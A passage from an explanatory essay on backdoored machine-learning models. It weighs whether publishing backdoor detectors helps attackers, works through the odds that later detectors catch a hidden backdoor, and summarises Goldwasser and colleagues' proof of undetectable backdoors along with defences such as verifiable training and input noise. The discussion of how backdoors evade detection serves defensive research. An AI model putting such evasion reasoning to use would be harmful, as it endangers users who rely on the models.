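The model leaves out several drawbacks. Scanning six times as many models produces about six times as many false alarms. Users may also check a model less carefully after a clean verdict, so a missed backdoor could do more damage than one nobody scanned for. The model also treats all backdoors as equally harmful, although attackers who take the trouble to consult a detector may be more dangerous than those who don't.

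### A released model must also pass later detectors

The toy model covers a single scan, but people may keep using an AI model for years. An attacker who uploads a new version still can't change the copies people have already downloaded. Each of those copies therefore has to pass later detectors as well as the one the attacker tested against.

Suppose a backdoored model passes today's detector, and users later check it with five new ones. If each has an independent 30 percent chance of catching it, the chance that at least one does is

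1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83.

In practice the chances won't be independent, because researchers often build new detectors on old ideas. If 60 percent of such models leave no trace that any of the five detectors can find, the chance that at least one detector catches such a model can't exceed 40 percent.

An attacker who needs a backdoor to stay hidden for a long time gains less from a copy of today's detector than opponents of publication assume, because later detectors may still find the backdoor. Publishing also helps other researchers build those detectors. But later detectors do little to stop an attacker who can do the damage in a week, and they help only once someone uses them to scan the old models again.

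An attacker who plants a backdoor in a public model is in much the same position as someone using a cipher. The trigger is the key, and anyone can study the model for as long as they like. But the attacker can't change the trigger in copies that people already have. The attacker would therefore want a backdoor that stays hidden even from people who know everything about the model except the trigger.

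### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) used cryptography in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* to prove that such backdoors exist in some cases. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company returns a model that works well but keeps a secret key, which it can use to slightly alter any application so that the model approves it.

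They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell the model from an honestly trained one. Efficient means, roughly, that the running time doesn't grow explosively with the size of the model. For every such test D,

P(D flags a backdoored model) − P(D flags a clean model) ≈ 0.

A detector with a false positive rate of 1 percent would therefore catch about 1 percent of these backdoors, no better than flagging models at random.

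Goldwasser and colleagues proved two main results. The first applies to any classifier, but only when the tester can do no more than submit inputs and read the outputs. Even with the original model for comparison, the tester can't feasibly find a single input on which the backdoored model gives a different output. The second result holds even if the tester has all the weights and the training data, but the researchers proved it only for two simple kinds of model. In this case, the dishonest company follows the normal training procedure on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses.

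Both results rest on standard assumptions that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient program to solve. Nobody has proved these assumptions, but cryptographers rely on similar ones to protect real communications.

If the assumptions hold, keeping a detector secret can't help against these backdoors, because the proofs cover every efficient test, including those nobody has published or invented. For the same reason, publishing a detector can't make them any harder to find. Whether to publish therefore matters only for backdoors that some practical test could catch.

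How many that leaves is uncertain. The result for testers who can see the weights doesn't cover large language models, so it doesn't prove that an attacker could hide a backdoor in one from a scanner like Microsoft's. But the result that covers any classifier suggests that testing a model only through an online service can never rule out a backdoor. Few attackers would need anything this sophisticated as long as most models go unscanned.

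Goldwasser and colleagues recommend looking for defences that don't depend on detection. A customer could require proof that the company ran the training program correctly, with random numbers that the customer supplied or could check. This would take much more computing power than ordinary training. It also works only if the customer knows which training program to ask for, and many customers are paying the company for that expertise.

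Another defence adds random noise to every input, which can stop a backdoor from working even if nobody knows it is there. The user must know roughly how much the backdoor changes an input, and the defence can fail if the attacker knows how much noise to expect. The amount of noise would then have to be kept secret, like the key in Kerckhoffs's principle. It is easy to change, but it makes a poor key because there are far fewer usable noise levels than a cipher has keys. Too much noise makes the model useless on ordinary inputs.
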